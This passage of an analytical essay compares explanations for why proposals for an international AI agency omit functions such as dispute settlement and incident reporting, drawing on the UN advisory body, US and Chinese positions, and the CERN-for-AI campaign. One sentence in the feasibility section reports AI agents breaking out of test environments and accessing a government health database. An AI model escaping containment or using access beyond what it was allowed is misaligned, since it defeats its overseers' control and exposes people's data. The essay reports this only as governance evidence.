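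None of the documents provides specifically for autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Precedent bias would explain this gap well, because none of the five organisations has had to govern something that acts by itself. But the documents' dates explain most of it equally well. Agents were a minor concern in 2021 and still unreliable in 2023, so it is unsurprising that the older frameworks omit them, whether or not they started from examples. The dates do not explain the omission from Schiff's chapter, which is recent, but that chapter forecasts how governance will develop and does not try to list everything an institution should do.

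Five frameworks are too few for a statistical comparison, and all of them use precedents to some extent. Even Stix illustrates most of her roles with existing bodies. Still, if precedents were the main cause of the gaps, the frameworks that didn't start from them should look clearly more complete. They do only on revising rules quickly, and only because of Stix, while on emergencies they look less complete.

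Researchers could test for precedent bias directly and cheaply with people who work on AI governance. Half would read a page about the IAEA and ICAO, the other half would read a page about how AI works, and everyone would then list the functions an international body would need. If the first half listed fewer kinds of function, or more often left out the same ones as each other, there would be the same kind of evidence for precedent bias as there already is for design fixation.

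### Functions that authors passed over

Some of the functions missing from the typologies exist in the organisations they cite, such as the IAEA's early notification of accidents and ICAO's procedure for settling disputes. Ho and colleagues cite both organisations but include neither function, so these omissions come from selective borrowing rather than from gaps in the examples.

Design fixation does not predict that proposals will leave out features of the institutions they are modelled on. Students in the experiments copied what they saw, so a student shown a measuring cup with an overflow device would presumably have been more likely to include one. But those students saw the whole drawing, whereas a busy author may know an organisation mainly by reputation and can copy only the features they know about. If so, advice to avoid precedents altogether would make the problem worse.

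The categories an author uses can also exclude useful functions. Schiff mentions accident investigation among the matters on which ICAO sets standards, but leaves it out of his comparison of aviation with the other three fields because none of his five choices is about learning from accidents. He drew those choices from debates about AI before he turned to aviation. A framework that starts from the features of AI can therefore omit a useful function that a closer look at an old organisation would have revealed.

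## Political feasibility as an explanation

Authors may have left out some functions on purpose because they expected governments to reject them. An author who wants results has little reason to propose a world court for AI that no major power would join, but good reason to mention the IAEA, because diplomats already know what it does. On this view, authors first limit their lists to what governments might accept, then add familiar organisations to make the result look normal. If so, the typologies would have the same gaps without the precedents.

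Political feasibility is a serious rival to precedent bias because it explains both the gaps in the typologies and their choice of organisations. If it is the right explanation, the missing functions should be the ones that governments resist most, and writers who need governments' approval should leave out more than writers who do not. The best evidence comes from the United Nations, whose advisers explained in print why they did not propose more.

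### The agency that the UN's advisers did not recommend

Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, four months after he spoke in favour of an AI agency. Its terms of reference included considering the functions, form and timeline of such an agency. In their interim report that year, the members listed seven functions in order of institutional "hardness". The softest was scanning the horizon and building scientific consensus, and the hardest was setting norms and holding people to them.

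*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, does not recommend creating an agency. Its seven recommendations are for a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network to build countries' AI capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest. The body said it went no further because nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and because member states had not shown "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation. It also considered what governments could realistically achieve within a year.

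It is hard to tell how much of this was due to politics. Some commenters on the interim report thought the harder functions would need a treaty first, while others wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". If Stewart was right in 2023 that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible, a weak case for an agency would itself leave states with little interest in creating one.

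The Advisory Body still described the agency it did not recommend. The table compares each of the six functions it suggested for a possible future agency with the closest recommendation it made for immediate action.

| Function of a possible agency | Closest recommendation in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Developing standards and norms for AI safety | A register of existing standards, and work to identify gaps |
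| Monitoring AI systems that could threaten peace or human rights | An annual scientific report on capabilities and risks |
| Receiving and investigating reports of incidents | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents at the policy dialogue |
| Verifying compliance with international obligations | None |
| Coordinating emergency responses and remedies for harm | None |
| Promoting cooperation on peaceful uses | The capacity network and the global fund |

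Politics probably explains much of the difference between the two columns, but it did not remove anything from the left-hand one. The members listed verification and emergency response but chose not to ask for them yet, so these are closer to acknowledged limits than to omissions.

Neither column includes settling disputes between states. Political feasibility is a poor explanation for this omission, because members willing to list verification and remedies for harm had no obvious political reason to leave out a tribunal.

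Politics may also have added functions. Three of the seven recommendations (the network, the fund and the data framework) are meant to spread the benefits of AI. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Those 118 countries are a majority in the General Assembly. Most of them lack the data centres that would be inspected, and have more to gain from shared computing power than from inspections. The IAEA rests on a similar bargain, helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully in return for safeguards. Precedent and politics would both produce these recommendations, so the recommendations do not help to distinguish the two explanations.

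The Advisory Body advised against dwelling on which organisation best matches AI, and preferred to ask which functions are needed. It pointed out that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons will probably be neither, and that civil aviation is easier to separate from military uses than general-purpose AI is. Yet it drew its main lessons from ICAO, FATF, the IPCC, CERN, the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board. Microsoft's volume covers the same six organisations under much the same four headings. These may be the organisations that officials know best, but the overlap is weak evidence that either group chose them to please governments, because Natasha Crampton, who helped to introduce Microsoft's volume, also sat on the Advisory Body.

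### What governments accepted

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. They agreed to the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, and asked for an office to coordinate the UN's digital technology work, but they did not create an agency. Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for any ambitious institutional design. Guterres had also scaled back his aims, and said that month that he fully supported the Advisory Body's recommendations, including "a small AI Office", according to the United Nations.

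Chesterman notes that in the Compact, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law by 2030, but merely called on technology companies to respect human rights.

A year later, the United States objected even to this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day Guterres launched the policy dialogue.

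The American position had not softened by September 2026. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Lack of attention was no longer the obstacle. In that year's general debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

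China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026), and it has also built an organisation outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and Guterres attended the signing (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). So some governments wanted a new organisation, less than two years after the Advisory Body had found little appetite for one. But founding an organisation among willing countries is much easier than giving one powers over both the United States and China.

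The United States and China have agreed on something narrower. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a new channel on AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The American government was therefore willing to discuss incidents with its main rival in the same week it rejected global governance.

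Guterres made his most recent appeal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

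The UN Secretary-General no longer asks for an agency, seemingly because of political resistance, but he still wants much of what an agency would do. The day after his appeal, he told the Security Council that governments need common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had mentioned aviation and nuclear energy mainly as sources of organisations to copy.

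Governments soon struggled to agree on a text far more modest than a proposal to inspect data centres. On 25 November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance with the support of only 79 countries, or 43% of those that took part, while 57 voted against it and 47 abstained. The United States and the European Union had both objected, although the text would do little more than endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

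Feasibility therefore explains very well what governments have adopted, perhaps better than need does. In 2024 the Advisory Body suggested that governments might reconsider an agency if there were a "prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed". Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of their test environments and into Hugging Face, and Australia's prime minister has disclosed that an OpenAI agent accessed a government database of health statistics. There is a reasonable case that the condition has been met, but governments have not created the agency.

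### Maas, Chesterman and the question of power

In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's review, complains that responses to new technology are often "grounded in shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". This is close to the precedent-bias claim, and Maas has catalogued more of these analogies than almost anyone. His remedy is better analysis of how technology changes society, how AI disrupts governance, and how overlapping international bodies affect one another. He offers tools for thinking about institutions and deliberately avoids recommending a single design.

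In his 2026 review of the book, Chesterman replies that nobody can separate the design of institutions from the distribution of power. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" and objects that the word hides who would have to act. States can control chips and markets, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. Even with a deeper analogy, neither group would necessarily want what Maas's "we" wants.

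Chesterman also argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He allows that governments sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe on that scale, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

If he is right about crises, precedents are weaker evidence of feasibility than they look. Ho and colleagues grouped their functions partly by what existing organisations do. The IAEA does show that governments once agreed to inspections, but they did so after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. An author who cites the IAEA to show that inspection of AI is realistic has to explain why governments would accept it without a comparable shock, and few of the typologies include such an explanation.

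In a 2021 law journal article, Chesterman proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. He later served as principal researcher for the UN's Advisory Body while it drafted the report that declined to recommend an agency. The precedent was the same both times, but only the Advisory Body had to persuade governments. This fits the feasibility explanation only loosely, because the Advisory Body's members were responsible for its conclusions and Chesterman may have changed his mind about the merits of an agency.

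### Did politics shape the typologies?

If political feasibility explains the gaps in the typologies, they should occur where governments would resist most. Binding dispute settlement seems to fit, because neither Ho and colleagues nor Microsoft lists it as a function, and a government that accepts a tribunal risks losing a case about a technology it considers vital. Emergency powers also fit if they would let an international official order a company to shut down a model. The few proposals for emergency response in Maas and Villalobos's review mostly concern foresight, coordination and early warning.

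The inclusion of enforcement does not fit this explanation. Governments resist inspections and restrictions on their own industries at least as strongly as they resist tribunals, so writers who were screening out whatever governments dislike would have removed inspections early. Yet enforcement is one of the seven models in that review, Chesterman names the IAEA first among the popular candidates, and OpenAI's founders and Ho and colleagues all included inspections.

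Some of the IAEA's popularity may not reflect support for inspection, because writers also cite it as a model for coordinating policy and sharing technology. An author might also propose inspection as an opening bid, expecting governments to settle for something milder. That possibility weakens political feasibility as an explanation, because an author who deliberately asks for too much has no political reason to leave options out.

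Incident reporting does not fit this explanation either. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, and the United States and China agreed to talk about AI incidents in 2026 despite their disagreement over global governance. Warning one another about accidents may be among the easiest things to ask of governments, but Ho and colleagues left it out of their eight functions while including inspections. If feasibility had guided their choices, they should have included incident reporting and left out inspections.

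The dates also pose a difficulty for this explanation. Ho and colleagues published their paper in July 2023, when the politics looked more promising than they do now. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park took place that November, and governments on several continents set up AI safety institutes. By 2025, as Chesterman recounts, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the next big summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. The American hostility of 2025 and 2026 could have caused the omissions in 2023 only if the authors foresaw it.

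Proposals also did not become more modest as governments became less willing to accept them. Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty both date from 2025, the year Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. Writers outside government seem to have felt free to disregard his position.

Politics could still have affected the typologies more subtly, by making authors vague. Proposing "an IAEA for AI" is much easier than saying who would vote, who would pay and whose data centres the inspectors would enter first. Governments object to details like these, so a cautious author might leave them out and describe only the institution's function. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague about the attributes an institution would need, but authors might also have omitted these details because they lacked space or hadn't worked them out.

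The proposal by Trager and colleagues is unusually specific, which makes it a useful check on the feasibility explanation. It includes trade restrictions that are among the most controversial measures anyone has suggested, but no way for countries to appeal against losing their certificates. An appeal process would make the scheme easier for governments to accept, so authors thinking mainly about feasibility should have included one.

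## The authors' fields and employers as an explanation

Political feasibility does not explain why Ho and colleagues proposed inspections but left out early warning of accidents, which governments accept more readily. The authors' fields and employers may explain it. People tend to propose the kind of institution that their training or job has taught them to notice, so an aviation lawyer might think of appeals and a physicist of a shared laboratory. Employers can also affect which ideas people are willing to recommend. Someone who works for an AI company may know that inspectors could visit its data centres and still have reasons not to recommend it.

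The test is whether authors who cite the same organisations omit different things when their fields or employers differ.

### Who wrote the typologies

Ho and colleagues list each author's employer on their title page, and Microsoft lists the posts held by its eight invited experts. These people's fields are harder to classify because several have worked in more than one.

| | Fields | Employers or posts |
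|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (11 people) | At least six political scientists, one computer scientist, one scholar of law and economics, three people who work across AI policy | Google DeepMind (3), OpenAI (1), a university and OpenAI (1), universities only or mainly (6) |
| Maas and Villalobos (2) | Law | Institute for Law & AI |
| Microsoft's experts (8) | Three lawyers, and one specialist each in physics, geography, political science, nuclear governance and climate | Universities (5), a law firm (2), the IPCC (1) |

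The six political scientists are Barnhart, Carnegie, Dafoe, Levi, Snidal and Trager, and Bengio is the computer scientist. Five of the eleven authors had ties to an AI company. Ho, Barnhart and Dafoe worked for Google DeepMind, and Brundage worked for OpenAI. Hadfield was a professor in Toronto and an independent contractor for OpenAI.

These numbers show what the authors were likely to know and whom they worked for, but they cannot show that either caused an omission, because eleven people produced a single list of functions and the paper does not identify who suggested what. Field and employer also overlap, since Barnhart and Dafoe were political scientists who worked at Google DeepMind. Political scientists quite likely write most of the work on international institutions, in which case six out of eleven would be unremarkable.

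The count for Microsoft is even less informative, because the company picked its organisations before its experts. It invited aviation lawyers because it was interested in ICAO. The precedents therefore determined the authors' backgrounds, which is the reverse of what this explanation assumes.

A larger count would help, but neither Hatz nor Maas and Villalobos sorted the works they reviewed by author background. Someone could do this for the proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected by recording each author's field, employer and precedents.

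### The campaign for a CERN for AI

*We Need a CERN for AI* (Rüland, 2025) examines how a group of scientists promoted one precedent and how the idea reached European Union policymakers. Between October 2023 and February 2024, Rüland interviewed 19 people, most of them computer scientists or EU officials and politicians, and spoke informally with two more. She compared their accounts with press reports and campaign documents to reconstruct the sequence of events. Supporters of the idea answered her requests more readily than opponents did, so she asked interviewees to put her in touch with critics and neutral observers. The study is careful, but it covers only one campaign.

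Two people separately proposed a CERN-like effort for AI in 2017. Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology and neural science in New York, argued that AI needed thousands of scientists working towards a common goal, as at CERN. A few months later Philipp Slusallek, a German professor of computer graphics, called for a "CERN for AI". Slusallek had trained as a physicist and admired how physicists organised their research. He came to know CERN through a European project whose managers had asked CERN's experts how to run a large collaboration. His case fits the idea that people's training influences which institutions they propose.

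In 2018 Slusallek, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens founded CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. They wanted a central, publicly funded hub with advanced computing, where researchers from the member laboratories would work temporarily. The same year, a group of machine-learning researchers proposed a rival organisation, ELLIS, modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has a networked structure. ELLIS would concentrate on machine learning, whereas CLAIRE was meant to cover all of AI.

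Both groups consisted largely of AI researchers, so their profession does not explain why one chose CERN as its model and the other did not. Their interests explain it better. CLAIRE hoped to surround the hub with its own laboratories, while a consultant told Rüland that ELLIS members would "give themselves up" if they accepted a single centre. ELLIS also had the reasonable technical objection that computing power, unlike a collider, does not have to be in one place. Oddly, supporters of the molecular biology laboratory had once promoted it as a CERN for biology, as Rüland points out in *How to lobby for large international science projects*.

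CLAIRE's founders gave interviews, wrote articles, contacted members of the European Parliament and raised the idea in the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group could not agree on it, partly because some members expected governments to argue over the site. The Commission later funded a network of centres, some run by CLAIRE's researchers and others by ELLIS's.

The campaigners argued mainly that Europe had succeeded with large projects such as CERN and Airbus, that it needed technological independence, and that it should build AI that reflected its values. In Science|Business, Hoos and Irgens warned that Europe was becoming deeply dependent on technology that a few foreign companies control. None of these arguments is about monitoring dangerous systems or responding to accidents. Researchers who need computers might well overlook those functions, but CLAIRE was proposing a laboratory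 and had no reason to list everything an international body could do.

By early 2024 some members of the European Parliament supported a CERN for AI, but the idea had not reached the EU's formal agenda. Rüland attributes this to the split among researchers, their lack of experience and time for lobbying, divided responsibility within the Commission, and the CERN label itself. One interviewee said that criticism had "tainted" the label. CLAIRE and a robotics association began to use it less and to ask for a €100 billion "moonshot", which would still include a CERN for AI.

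The campaigners could play down the precedent without giving up the proposal, so they seem to have used CERN more to promote the idea than to design it. Politicians used the name even more loosely. In February 2025, more than seven years after Slusallek's proposal, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. Science|Business also reported that Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association said RAISE, the Commission's virtual institute for AI in science, "can be anything to anybody".

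### What Microsoft would gain

Microsoft builds AI products and rents out computing power, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate both. Its 2024 recommendations would help the company. Microsoft wants countries to base their rules on common standards and suggests they could eventually recognise one another's certificates, as the EU already does with some partners for machinery and medical devices. A company that sells in many countries would then have fewer tests to repeat. Microsoft also wants to widen access to AI infrastructure and skills, which would probably bring it more customers. In the same chapter, it mentions over $17.5 billion of its own new investment in AI and cloud infrastructure.

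Microsoft gives public-spirited reasons for these recommendations. It says consistent rules would let businesses spend money on safety instead of redundant paperwork, and would help small firms sell abroad. Its example is BeeOdiversity, a Belgian start-up that uses AI to identify pesticides in pollen from bees. Microsoft's interest in the recommendations is a reason to check them, but doesn't make them wrong. The arguments are sensible, and a government with no AI industry might accept them too.

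The recommendation on oversight is a more useful test, because precedent and company interest would lead to different recommendations. Microsoft describes the IAEA's inspections as part of one of its two models for managing global risks. An author who copied the IAEA would probably propose international inspectors. Microsoft instead recommends that developers answer directly to their home governments, which is what we would expect of a company that did not want international inspectors in its data centres. Its stated reason is that many countries may worry about inspections leaking sensitive information. This argument about political feasibility may be true even though it suits the company.

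However, Microsoft also proposes rules that would constrain its own business. A company that rents out computing power for highly capable models would need a licence from its home government. To get one, it would have to meet security standards and check its customers. Microsoft might lose some customers, though a large company can afford the compliance costs more easily than a small competitor. Microsoft's plan, at least as written, is an exception to Chesterman's observation that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice.

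The evidence from Ho and colleagues is also mixed. The five authors with company ties co-wrote a paper that discusses inspecting data centres, and OpenAI's founders had asked for inspections two months earlier. But the one function that partly disappeared from the detailed proposals was control of inputs, which could limit developers' access to chips. Ho and colleagues also warn that their AI Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the leading companies. Someone outside those companies might see that as an advantage, since the researchers would be more independent, but six authors from outside the companies signed the same paper.

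### Comparing lawyers with other authors

If training explains the omissions, lawyers should be the least likely to leave out dispute settlement, and there is some evidence that they are. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, who described ICAO's procedure for settling disputes for Microsoft, practise aviation law. Paul Nemitz, who proposed an international court, is also a lawyer. Ho and colleagues, who left out ICAO's procedure, are mostly not lawyers.

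But Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton, who introduced Microsoft's volume, are also lawyers, and the volume's list of functions also omits dispute settlement. Hadfield, a law professor, was one of Ho's co-authors. Legal training may make people more likely to think of a court, but it does not guarantee that they will propose one.

This explanation is harder to test on computer scientists, because few of them have written typologies. The nearest comparison is between OpenAI's founders, who are technologists and executives, and Ho's co-authors, who are mostly political scientists. Both groups cited the IAEA and proposed audits and inspections, and neither included early warning of accidents. Precedent bias predicts that people from different fields will make similar proposals, but it doesn't predict that both groups would leave out early warning, because the IAEA has an early-warning system. The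 two groups were also not fully independent, since Brundage worked for OpenAI.

Ho and Trager each co-wrote the other's 2023 paper, so comparing the two papers keeps some of the people the same. Only Trager's, which follows ICAO closely, relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Their training had not changed between the two papers, so something else explains the difference, perhaps the closer attention to ICAO, the different co-authors, or the narrower purpose of setting out a single scheme. Neither paper gives countries a way to contest a decision. ICAO has a procedure for this, but relying more heavily on ICAO did not lead the authors to include it, so the omission may come from them.

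### How background affects the choice of precedent

The two explanations are hard to separate because an author's background affects which organisations the author knows. In 2021, for example, Dafoe and Zaidi published a study of the 1940s plans for international control of nuclear technology, one of the works that Hatz reviews. Two years later, Dafoe's paper with Ho cited the Atomic Development Authority, which came out of those plans. An author who had not studied that period might have cited only the IAEA's fuel bank.

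Snidal's work may have had a similar effect. He and Felicity Vabulas collected data on informal organisations. Julia Morse uses the data in her chapter for Microsoft to show that such organisations have more than doubled since the Cold War. FATF is one of the best-known informal organisations, and Ho and colleagues cite it. This is weaker evidence than Dafoe's case, because FATF was already familiar in the debate and Microsoft found it there too.

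People who know an organisation well do not always want to copy it. Trevor Findlay, who wrote about the IAEA for Microsoft, warns that AI may be even harder to govern than nuclear technology. He advises against permanently dividing countries into "haves" and "have nots", and against letting any single country keep a treaty from taking effect, as several have done with the nuclear test ban. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who once ran CERN, points out that an AI organisation, unlike CERN, would presumably not need infrastructure that takes decades to build. Slusallek and Marcus, who wanted to copy CERN, worked in other fields. Opinion on an IAEA for AI split similarly in 2023, with nuclear specialists mostly against it. One exception is Hatz, who works partly at a nuclear disarmament centre and defends the nuclear comparison.

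An author's background could therefore cause an omission by limiting which organisations the author knows. Learning about another organisation should then fix the omission, unless background also affects what the author considers important. Microsoft's project came close to testing this. Its staff learned about the Financial Stability Board's response to crises and ICAO's procedure for disputes, and they included emergency response in their framework but not dispute settlement.
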